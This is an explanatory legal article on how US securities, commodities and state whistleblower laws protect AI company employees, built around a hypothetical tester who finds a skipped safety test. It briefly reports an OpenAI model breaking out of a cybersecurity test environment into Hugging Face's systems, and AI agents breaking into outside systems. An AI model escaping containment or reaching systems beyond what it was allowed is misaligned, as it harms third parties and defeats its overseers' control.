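# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees under US securities and commodities law

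## The federal whistleblower programs and what each one offers

A whistleblower is someone, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to a person who can act on it. For example, a tester might work at an AI developer that has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out the tests it will run on its models and the safeguards it will apply. The tester finds that colleagues skipped a required test on a model already on sale, and that a manager approved the release anyway. The tester thinks somebody should know, and wonders whether they could lose their job for reporting it.

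No US federal law specifically protects AI company employees who report a danger, so the tester has to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The three most important protections are Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers people who report fraud at companies that sell shares or bonds to the public, and two programs created by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, bonds and the companies that sell them, runs one program, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, swaps and related markets, runs the other. All three deal with financial misconduct, so they help the tester only if the skipped test is also a financial matter, for example because the company misled its investors about it.

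### Three things a whistleblower law can do

People use "whistleblower protection" loosely, for at least three kinds of legal help that do not always come together.

A law can forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment of an employee for making a report. Most American employees have no fixed term, and an employer may ordinarily dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids. A retaliation ban makes reporting one of the forbidden reasons. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an explainer from a legal research institute, gives the usual justification that fewer people would report crimes if companies could fire them for it, and that the public interest in enforcing the law is worth some interference with freedom of contract. The company can still fire the tester, but the tester then has a legal claim, with deadlines and remedies that vary by statute.

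Retaliation bans also tend to cover only the employment relationship. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a fact sheet from the U.S. House of Representatives office that advises on whistleblowing, lists several tactics that most of the statutes do not prohibit. An employer may start an investigation designed to discredit the employee, sue for defamation, or refer the employee to prosecutors on a false pretext. Someone may also post the employee's personal details online.

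A law can also offer people money to come forward. Under an award program, the government gives a successful whistleblower a share of the penalties it collects. An award doesn't prevent a dismissal, and it arrives only after the agency has won a case and collected money. But the prospect of an award gives people a financial reason to report, even though they may find it hard to get hired in the same field again.

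The remaining kind of help concerns contracts. Technology companies often have their staff sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid sharing confidential information outside the company. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI points out that it can still deter employees, who cannot know what a court will do. In the best-known example from the AI industry, OpenAI until 2024 made departing employees choose between signing a promise never to criticise the company and giving up equity they had already earned. It apologised and promised to drop the terms after the press reported them.

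Lawmakers can deal with this kind of gag clause in two ways. They can make the clause void, so that the company cannot enforce it, or they can prohibit using a contract to keep someone from talking to the authorities, so that a regulator can punish the company even if no employee sues. The difference matters to the tester, who may have signed such an agreement on the first day of work and does not want to challenge it in court.

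### No general protection for private-sector workers

Congress has never passed a general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers in private companies. As LawAI explains, private-sector whistleblowers have federal protection only where a statute on a particular industry or subject provides it.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency, investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes, according to its *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart*. *Whistleblower Provisions in More Than 20 Laws*, a guide from PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, describes laws in fields including the environment, food safety, health care, nuclear power, transportation, pipelines and financial regulation. A railway worker who reports a breach of rail safety rules has a statute to rely on, as does a worker in a food-packing plant. The Occupational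 Safety and Health Act covers employers in general, including the tester's, but it concerns hazards to people at work, which do not include a model that could help a stranger attack a power grid.

The statutes also differ in which reports they protect. Some protect only reports that a law has been broken, while others also protect warnings about dangerous conditions that break no law. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is close to what the tester has found, but it covers federal employees, and the tester works for the developer. A government scientist who discovered the same skipped test would have much stronger protection.

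This unevenness arises partly because Congress has tended to act after a disaster and to legislate for the industry that caused it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces this pattern in finance, where an accounting scandal led to Sarbanes-Oxley and a banking crisis led to Dodd-Frank. AI has no equivalent yet. The House fact sheet lists technology workers among employees without a statute of their own, and suggests that they may be able to use the Occupational Safety and Health Act or Sarbanes-Oxley "where appropriate". Some state laws go further than federal law, and proposals for a federal AI whistleblower law are before Congress. In early December 2026, the main federal proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were still bills and drafts, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

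### Sarbanes-Oxley: protection for reporting fraud

Enron, a Texas energy trading company, hid its debts in off-the-books partnerships and collapsed in December 2001. Its shareholders lost nearly everything. Some employees had seen the problem early, but a "corporate code of silence", a phrase from the time that Sayidali and colleagues use, kept the information inside the company. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley the following year. The heading of section 806, in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), describes its aim: "Protection for employees of publicly traded companies who provide evidence of fraud".

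Coverage depends on the meaning of two terms, "security" and "reporting company". A security is, roughly, a stake or claim bought as an investment, such as a share in a company, a bond or an option to buy shares. Any company that raises money by selling shares is selling securities, even if the public cannot buy them on an exchange. A reporting company is one that has securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. Reporting companies usually have shares listed on a stock exchange. Every other company is a private company, whatever its size.

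Some AI developers are publicly listed and others are not. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has long been a listed company. By December 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had also gone public. OpenAI was still private, although its models had more users than those of many listed firms.

Section 806 applies to reporting companies. The current text, in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, also covers subsidiaries whose results go into a reporting company's consolidated accounts, credit-rating agencies, and the officers, contractors and agents of any of these. The 2002 version did not mention subsidiaries. None of these employers may discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against an employee in the terms of the job because the employee made a protected report, meaning one whose subject and recipient are both covered by the law.

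The subjects are mail fraud, wire fraud (fraud by telephone, email or the internet), bank fraud, securities and commodities fraud, violations of any SEC rule, and violations of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct was a violation, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

The employee can report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or another person inside the company with authority to investigate the problem or stop it. For the tester, this is the most natural of the three laws to use, since most people who find something wrong at work start by telling their boss.

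Section 806 offers no award. Employees cannot sign away their rights under it, and a clause in an employment contract that requires private arbitration of such disputes instead of court is unenforceable. These provisions preserve an employee's claim after retaliation, but they do not penalize a company merely for having its staff sign agreements to stay silent.

### The SEC program: protection and money for reporting to the regulator

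The 2008 financial crisis led Congress to try again. Banks had sold investments built on bad mortgages, investors had misjudged the risk, and regulators had missed much of it. Dodd-Frank, enacted on July 21, 2010, added section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act, the 1934 statute that governs securities trading. The SEC says the resulting whistleblower program is meant to encourage people to give it "specific, timely and credible information" about possible securities law violations.

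Those laws cover a wide range of conduct, including falsified accounts, insider trading and false statements to people who are deciding whether to invest. Whether a false statement breaks the law depends largely on whether the misstated fact was material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it when deciding whether to buy or sell. Investors will care if a company hides a defect in the product that brings in most of its revenue, but not if it overstates how many of its staff cycle to work. A skipped safety test could fall anywhere between the two, depending on the model, the test and what the company had told investors about them.

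In the U.S. Code, Section 21F's ban on retaliation begins "No employer", and nothing in that sentence limits it to reporting companies, so it covers more employers than Sarbanes-Oxley does. Section 21F is narrower about who must receive the report. It defines a whistleblower as an individual who provides information about a securities violation to the SEC, so an employee who reports only to a manager does not fit the definition.

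When the SEC obtains more than $1 million in penalties and other payments, the award is between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The whistleblower need not work for the company; a customer or a former employee can qualify. Whistleblowers can report anonymously through a lawyer, but they must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays them. The SEC must keep that identity confidential, with exceptions such as a public proceeding in which the accused is entitled to the information. A tester who doesn't want their employer to find out may value this confidentiality more than the right to sue after a dismissal.

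The rules that put the program into effect (SEC, 2011) cover gagging contracts, which the section itself does not specifically address. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can bring a case against a company for breaking this rule even if no whistleblower has come forward.

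### The CFTC program: the same design for another set of markets

Dodd-Frank gave the CFTC its own whistleblower program in section 23 of the Commodity Exchange Act. The Act uses "commodity" far more broadly than its everyday sense of a raw material such as wheat, oil or copper, to include currencies, interest rates and most other things on which people trade futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. A swap is an agreement to exchange payments whose size depends on a price, a rate or an event. After swaps spread losses through the financial system in 2008, Dodd-Frank put most of them under the CFTC's supervision.

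The program exists to catch fraud and manipulation in these markets. The CFTC publishes alerts to tell potential whistleblowers what its enforcement staff want to hear about. One covers spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Others cover the misuse of confidential information in trading, bribery, fraud in cryptocurrencies and carbon credits, and the gangs behind online romance scams, but no alert covers the safety of AI models.

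Section 23 closely follows section 21F. It has the same "No employer" opening, $1 million threshold and award range of 10 to 30 percent, and its definition of a whistleblower also requires a report to the agency. Section 23 goes further on contracts. Like section 806 but unlike section 21F, the statute itself prevents employees from signing away their rights and invalidates arbitration clauses. According to the CFTC, employers also may not use or threaten to use a confidentiality agreement to keep people from contacting the agency's staff. An employee with something to report about commodities therefore has both protections against being silenced by contract, though few AI employees will have such information.

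### The three programs side by side

The table sets out the terms of each law as Congress wrote them.

| Program | Employers covered | Subjects covered | Who must receive the report | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Reporting companies, their consolidated subsidiaries, credit-rating agencies, and the contractors of these | Mail, wire, bank, securities and commodities fraud; SEC rules; fraud against shareholders | A federal agency, Congress, or a supervisor or investigator inside the company | None |
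| SEC program, section 21F | Any employer | Violations of the securities laws | The SEC | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| CFTC program, section 23 | Any employer | Violations of the Commodity Exchange Act | The CFTC | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |

Suppose the tester works for a listed company that has told its shareholders every model passes the skipped test before release. If the tester reasonably believes the company deceived its shareholders, they can tell a supervisor and have a fair argument for protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. If a private company made the same statement to its investors, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not apply, and the tester would need to go to the SEC. The CFTC program would apply only if the skipped test was relevant to a commodities market. If the company had made no statement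 about the test to anyone outside, and skipping it broke no rule in the table's third column, none of the three laws would protect the tester's report, even if the model was very dangerous.

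## Three views of how well these programs serve AI employees

A tester asking for advice would hear three different answers. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers would ask whether the company had misled its investors and, if it had, would recommend a tip to the SEC. Many AI safety researchers would say that the existing programs don't cover the dangers they worry about most, and that Congress needs to pass a new law. The company would want the tester to use its own hotline first.

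The people who hold these three views agree more than the division suggests. The lawyer who has done most to promote the SEC route also supports a new law, and the best-known group of AI whistleblowers accepts that employees should start with an internal process if a good one exists.

### Using the laws that already exist

Stephen Kohn is the most prominent advocate of using the current programs. He co-founded and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, and practises at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. In its guide for potential clients, *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, the firm concedes that no whistleblower law deals specifically with AI, but tells AI employees that they "are protected and can blow the whistle on certain misconduct" through the SEC and CFTC programs.

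On this view, fraud law applies regardless of the product, even if Congress did not foresee it. A company that deceives investors about a language model's safety tests breaks the same law as one that deceives them about a drug trial. An employee with evidence can file a tip now, while a new statute may take years.

The firm's list of reportable conduct includes making public statements that don't match what the company knows internally, and failing to tell potential investors about evidence of major risks. Both could describe the skipped test. The firm adds that a company without listed shares may still come under the SEC program if it has filed a Form D, the notice sent to the SEC when a company sells securities under an exemption from registration.

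Anonymity is a large part of the appeal. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, called frontier models, so an employee known as an informer may have few places left to work. A lawyer can file the tip and handle all contact with the agency's staff. This helps less if only three people knew that a test was skipped, since the company could probably guess who reported it. The prospect of an award also matters because an employee's shares can be worth millions of dollars, and a few months of back pay would be poor compensation for losing them.

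The firm describes agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC as "not only unenforceable but also illegal". If so, an employee may have a securities violation to report even when the danger that the agreement conceals is legal. In July 2024, after filing a complaint about OpenAI's agreements, Kohn asked the SEC in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* to investigate both the agreements and "the underlying issues or misconduct that employees may have been intimidated from disclosing". An investigation of the agreements could therefore bring a safety problem to the SEC's attention.

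Lawyers for employers also take the risk seriously. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warns corporate clients of SEC scrutiny of what companies tell investors about AI. It recommends that they check the evidence behind their claims in marketing, fundraising and investor materials, and review their confidentiality agreements for anything that might discourage a report to the SEC. Both firms have services to sell, but they serve opposite sides and agree that these laws can apply to AI companies.

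The list from Kohn's firm is too broad in one respect, because it includes safety concerns that may interest "any federal, regulatory, or law enforcement agency". A concern can interest a national security agency without involving a securities violation, in which case the SEC program would not protect the person who reported it. The guide also cites an October 2023 executive order on AI as official policy, although President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

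Kohn also does not consider the existing programs enough. When senators introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, Kohn welcomed it as a turning point, and the National Whistleblower Center later joined 21 other groups in a letter supporting it. The first view is therefore best understood as advice about what to do until such a law passes.

### Dangers that break no law

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

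The letter grew out of the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports AI insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk shares worth roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down over the shares, but he remained bound by a confidentiality agreement from his first days at the company.

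The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how weak their safeguards are, but have little obligation to tell anyone. Employees, they said, are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments can oversee them properly. Yet "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", and no law yet regulates many of the risks the signers had in mind.

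They addressed their demands to the companies rather than to Congress. They asked the companies to stop making agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, and for a promise not to punish anyone who goes public with confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

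LawAI gives an example of the gap. A company's internal tests show that a user could, with a little effort, bypass a model's safeguards and get very effective help with making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. An employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government, but most whistleblower statutes offer no protection unless the release broke a law or regulation.

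In July 2026, an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body beforehand. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime, but a useful warning has to come before the break-in, and running an inadequately sealed test environment may not be a crime.

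The other half of the complaint is about who receives the report. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* objects that AI staff must "attempt to make their concerns relevant to SEC legislation". The SEC exists to protect investors. Its staff can judge whether a company misdescribed its testing, but they have no special expertise in whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons work. A penalty for misleading shareholders might also come long after the model's release. The SEC can pass a tip to other authorities, which weakens the objection, but an employee would still have to frame a public danger as a harm to investors to be heard. LawAI would prefer a designated government office with experience handling sensitive information about AI security.

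How much the programs miss depends on how often a serious danger involves neither a broken law nor a misled investor. This is probably less common than when the thirteen employees wrote their letter. AI companies have since published more safety promises, and Anthropic and SpaceX have sold shares to the public, so a skipped test is more likely to contradict something investors have heard. The objection still fully applies where a company promised nothing.

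### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to close this gap on May 15, 2025, with senators from both parties. In his office's release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he said that "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a matching bill in the House.

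The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would be a fully AI-specific law because it would protect some reports about AI risks whether or not the company had broken another law. It covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. It also covers reports of an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

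The last phrase addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter. Luskin emphasises in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would not have to prove that anyone broke a law. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe to satisfy it.

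However, the wording is slightly narrower than its supporters tend to suggest. It protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, and an employee who reports a problem the day they discover it may not yet have seen anyone fail to respond. An employee who made a reasonable mistake would still be protected, but courts would have to decide what counts as an appropriate response. The tester has a stronger case because a manager knew about the skipped test and approved the release anyway.

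The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of practically any business, so it would no longer matter whether the company had sold shares to the public. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress, or internally to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not list journalists or the general public, so it does not fully meet the letter's last demand. It also does not create the specialised reporting office that LawAI recommends.

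An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a summary by a bill-tracking service, lists a six-year deadline for workers to file, but that deadline applies to the lawsuit. The complaint to the Labor Department comes first and follows the procedure in an existing aviation whistleblower statute, which allows only 90 days. An employee who relied on the six-year deadline could miss the earlier one and lose the claim.

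Under S. 1792, no contract could waive these rights, and no employer could require private arbitration first. The bill follows section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley on both points, and like that section it has no penalty for merely asking people to sign such terms. It also offers no award, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Whistleblowing Developments* (2025) notes. An employee with evidence of securities fraud would still have good reason to go to the SEC, which is partly why Kohn can support both.

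The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the 22 groups that wrote in favour of the bill, including whistleblower organisations, consumer advocates and AI policy groups. Published accounts of the bill name no open opponent. LawAI found that even industry figures who usually resist AI regulation had objected to whistleblower proposals less than one might expect. Legisletter records lobbying by one organisation, the software trade group BSA, but does not give its position. Companies could still be resisting the bill in private.

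But the bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced, and Legisletter listed no further action by June 2026. Only one of the committee's 23 members was a sponsor.

Its supporters have since tried to pass its protections through other bills. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The same month, a draft of a much larger AI bill from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included a section against retaliation.

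None of this had become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still working on the defense bill. In August, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent.

Part of the difficulty may be that nobody treats whistleblower protection as the most urgent issue. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders demanding binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Near the end, they listed whistleblower protections among "other important measures" that deserved attention but were not part of their minimum demands. Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed S. 1792 the year before.

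### Starting inside the company

Few people have argued at length that company channels should come first. The view appears mostly in what AI companies do and in the agreements they sign, but there is a reasonable case for it.

A manager can stop a release the same afternoon, while a regulator may need months to understand the complaint. Colleagues may also know something the worried employee does not. The tester, for example, might learn that another team had run an equivalent test the week before. Debevoise, which advises employers to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, notes that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack context about a company's competing priorities.

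The strongest reason is secrecy. LawAI, which wants a new whistleblower law, warns that a careless one could do harm. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. For example, an employee's evidence that a model can help build a biological weapon may itself help someone build one.

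Congress already tried to draw this line in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives employees immunity from liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an employee who reports a lawful danger. People who favour internal channels can treat this as a sensible limit, while those who want a new law see it as another example of the same gap.

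OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken steps towards building channels that employees might trust. According to AIWI, OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024, published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and expanded the policy in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to agencies such as the SEC. Anthropic has removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements and stated that its confidentiality terms cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety.

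AIWI cites an index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The index scores companies on whether they have made clear that their agreements do not block reports about safety. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI zero. In January 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. AIWI found that the policy's ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise without legal force, and that it is unclear how independent the complaint handlers are of the company's lawyers and executives.

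The White House has backed the voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, after a month of disclosures about AI agents breaking into outside systems, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and SpaceXAI signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four commitments: internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors, and an independent committee to review the findings. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

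None of the four commitments directly concerns whistleblowers. They could still help the tester, since an outside auditor who asks the right questions might discover the skipped test without anyone risking their job. But an employee who volunteers information to an auditor may not be protected from retaliation, because neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor S. 1792 names outside auditors among those to whom employees can safely report.

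Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". The article cites OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shortly after the signing, in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information. Lau and colleagues also note a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that report is accurate, those employees did what the third view recommends without success.

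The signers of the Right to Warn letter saw a place for internal reporting. They accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. But they wanted this process to reach regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board, and they wanted to keep the freedom to go public until it existed. Saunders, one of the signers, separates trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety details that give no competitive advantage, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. The danger of leaks is a good reason to guard trade secrets closely, but company agreements usually cover both kinds of information.

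The third view conflicts more sharply with the first, because awards can draw people away from internal channels. Debevoise makes this point about a Justice Department program, started in 2024, that pays for information about certain corporate crimes. The program rewards only information that the government does not already have, so an employee who tells the company first risks having the company report it to the government before they do.

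### What California already adds

Most of the companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in California, and LawAI regards section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, a general employment statute, as the most important protection their staff have. It forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. It applies to public and private employers, and it prohibits company policies that prevent such reports. The statute is far broader than Sarbanes-Oxley and protects, for example, an employee who reports a breach of a local fire code or one who reports securities fraud to a manager at a private company.

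The employee must still point to a law that someone might have broken. Some other states offer broader protection. An Illinois statute protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as another exception to the usual rule. These laws help only the employees they cover, and much of the frontier AI workforce is in California.

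California narrowed the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. An employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority to address the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk".

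That term covers only the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI, commenting on an earlier draft with a threshold of 100 people, gave the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final law has a lower threshold but still does not list conventional explosives.

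The final version also protects fewer people. LawAI had praised the draft for including contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. SB 53 now covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester would qualify, but an engineer from another team who noticed the same problem might not.

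California law may also protect that engineer. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework promises a test and the company skips it, the company may have broken state law, and section 1102.5 protects employees who report a breach of state law, whatever their job. SB 53 also requires these developers to give staff covered by the Act an anonymous internal reporting channel, so California already mandates part of what the third view leaves to goodwill. For a Californian tester at a large developer, the two statutes together probably offer better protection against retaliation than any of the federal programs, although neither pays an award.

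Congress could take some of this away through preemption, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Obernolte's draft has a subtitle called "Federalization". Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate to let states go further than the federal minimum.

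Such a provision could plainly displace SB 53. Section 1102.5 is safer because it governs employment in general and does not mention AI. But it would be less useful to AI employees without SB 53, since a developer that ignored its own safety framework might no longer be breaking any law. The effect would depend largely on the provision's final wording and on whether Congress passed something like S. 1792 at the same time. In early December 2026, both California statutes were still in force.

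Which advice the tester should follow depends on several disputed points. The SEC route is little use to someone at OpenAI unless the program covers private companies. The safety failure must also count as a violation of securities law or, for a tip to the CFTC, of commodities law. Going to a manager first is only safe if the law protects people who have not yet told a regulator. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement needs to know what it can lawfully forbid. Even a well-founded tip may achieve little if the agencies seldom act on tips or pay for them.

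## Whether employees of privately held AI companies are covered

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees only if their employer is a reporting company or has close enough ties to one, so two testers who discover the same skipped test at different developers can have different rights. The SEC and CFTC whistleblower programs apply regardless of the employer's status. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private, so section 806 gave their staff little protection. By December 2026, it covered staff at Anthropic and xAI but not at OpenAI.

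### The employer test in Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 806 is codified at 18 U.S.C. 1514A. According to the text OSHA publishes, it covers an employer that has "securities registered under section 12" of the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under section 15(d) of that Act.

A company usually registers securities under section 12 to list them on an exchange such as the Nasdaq. Section 15(d) covers companies that have sold securities to the public using a registration statement, the disclosure document that the SEC reviews before a public sale. These companies must then file regular reports, even if no exchange lists the securities. A developer without listed shares could therefore come under section 806 by selling bonds to the public. Large private companies usually avoid this by selling bonds only to big institutions, under an exemption from registration.

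Section 806 covers employees of a subsidiary or affiliate if the reporting company includes its finances in consolidated statements, which present a parent and the companies it controls as a single business. Dodd-Frank added this wording in 2010, after some employers had argued that subsidiaries were exempt. If they were, a listed company could easily avoid section 806 by moving its AI staff to a subsidiary with no registered securities. In *Johnson v. Siemens Building Technologies* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, ruled that the amendment clarified what the Act already meant, so employees with older cases could rely on it too, according to The Employment Law Group, a law firm. Section 806 covers Google DeepMind's staff through Alphabet and xAI's through SpaceX.

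An OpenAI employee who claimed to be covered because OpenAI is an "affiliate" of Microsoft would probably lose. In securities law, an affiliate is ordinarily a company that another one controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and it has recorded a share of OpenAI's losses in its own accounts, but it treats OpenAI as an investment and does not consolidate it.

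### Unlisted companies that have to register

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a company to register a class of shares once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are mostly institutions and wealthy individuals. Once the company registers, section 806 applies even if its shares never trade on an exchange.

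Any leading AI developer has far more than $10 million in assets, so the number of shareholders decides whether the rule applies. The rule often doesn't cover a company with thousands of employee shareholders. Since 2012, the count has excluded people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan, provided the company issued the shares under an exemption from registration. The count also generally includes only holders named on the company's own register, so if 400 people invest through one fund, the fund normally counts as a single holder.

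The old rule was much stricter, with a limit of 500 holders of any kind, and was part of the reason Google and Facebook listed their shares. A private developer can now stay below the limit for years if it controls who buys shares from its staff, because outside buyers count towards it.

A company that passed the limit and failed to register would be breaking securities law. Its employees might still have no claim under section 806, because the first half of the test depends on whether the securities are registered, and an employee would have to persuade a court to extend it to securities that should be registered. They could, however, report the failure to the SEC and rely on the SEC program.

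### When coverage begins in a public offering

A company going public must complete several steps before section 806 applies. It usually first submits a draft registration statement on Form S-1, which the SEC reviews confidentially. Later it files a public version and markets the shares to investors. The duty to file reports under section 15(d) arises only when the SEC declares the statement effective. Registration under section 12 normally takes effect at about the same time, and trading usually opens the next morning.

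OpenAI had announced only the first of these steps by December 2026. *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company's June announcement that it had submitted a confidential S-1. OpenAI said it had not decided on the timing because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". The draft registers no securities and creates no duty to file reports, so it did not bring OpenAI's employees under section 806. On December 1, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company now expected to list in the first half of 2027.

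Other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley can apply before a company goes public. Many of the Act's duties fall on an "issuer", which the Act generally defines by the same two tests as section 806, while also including companies that have filed a registration statement that is not yet effective (official text, govinfo 2019). Section 806 doesn't use this term. Congress evidently knew how to include companies preparing to go public, and it chose narrower wording for the retaliation ban.

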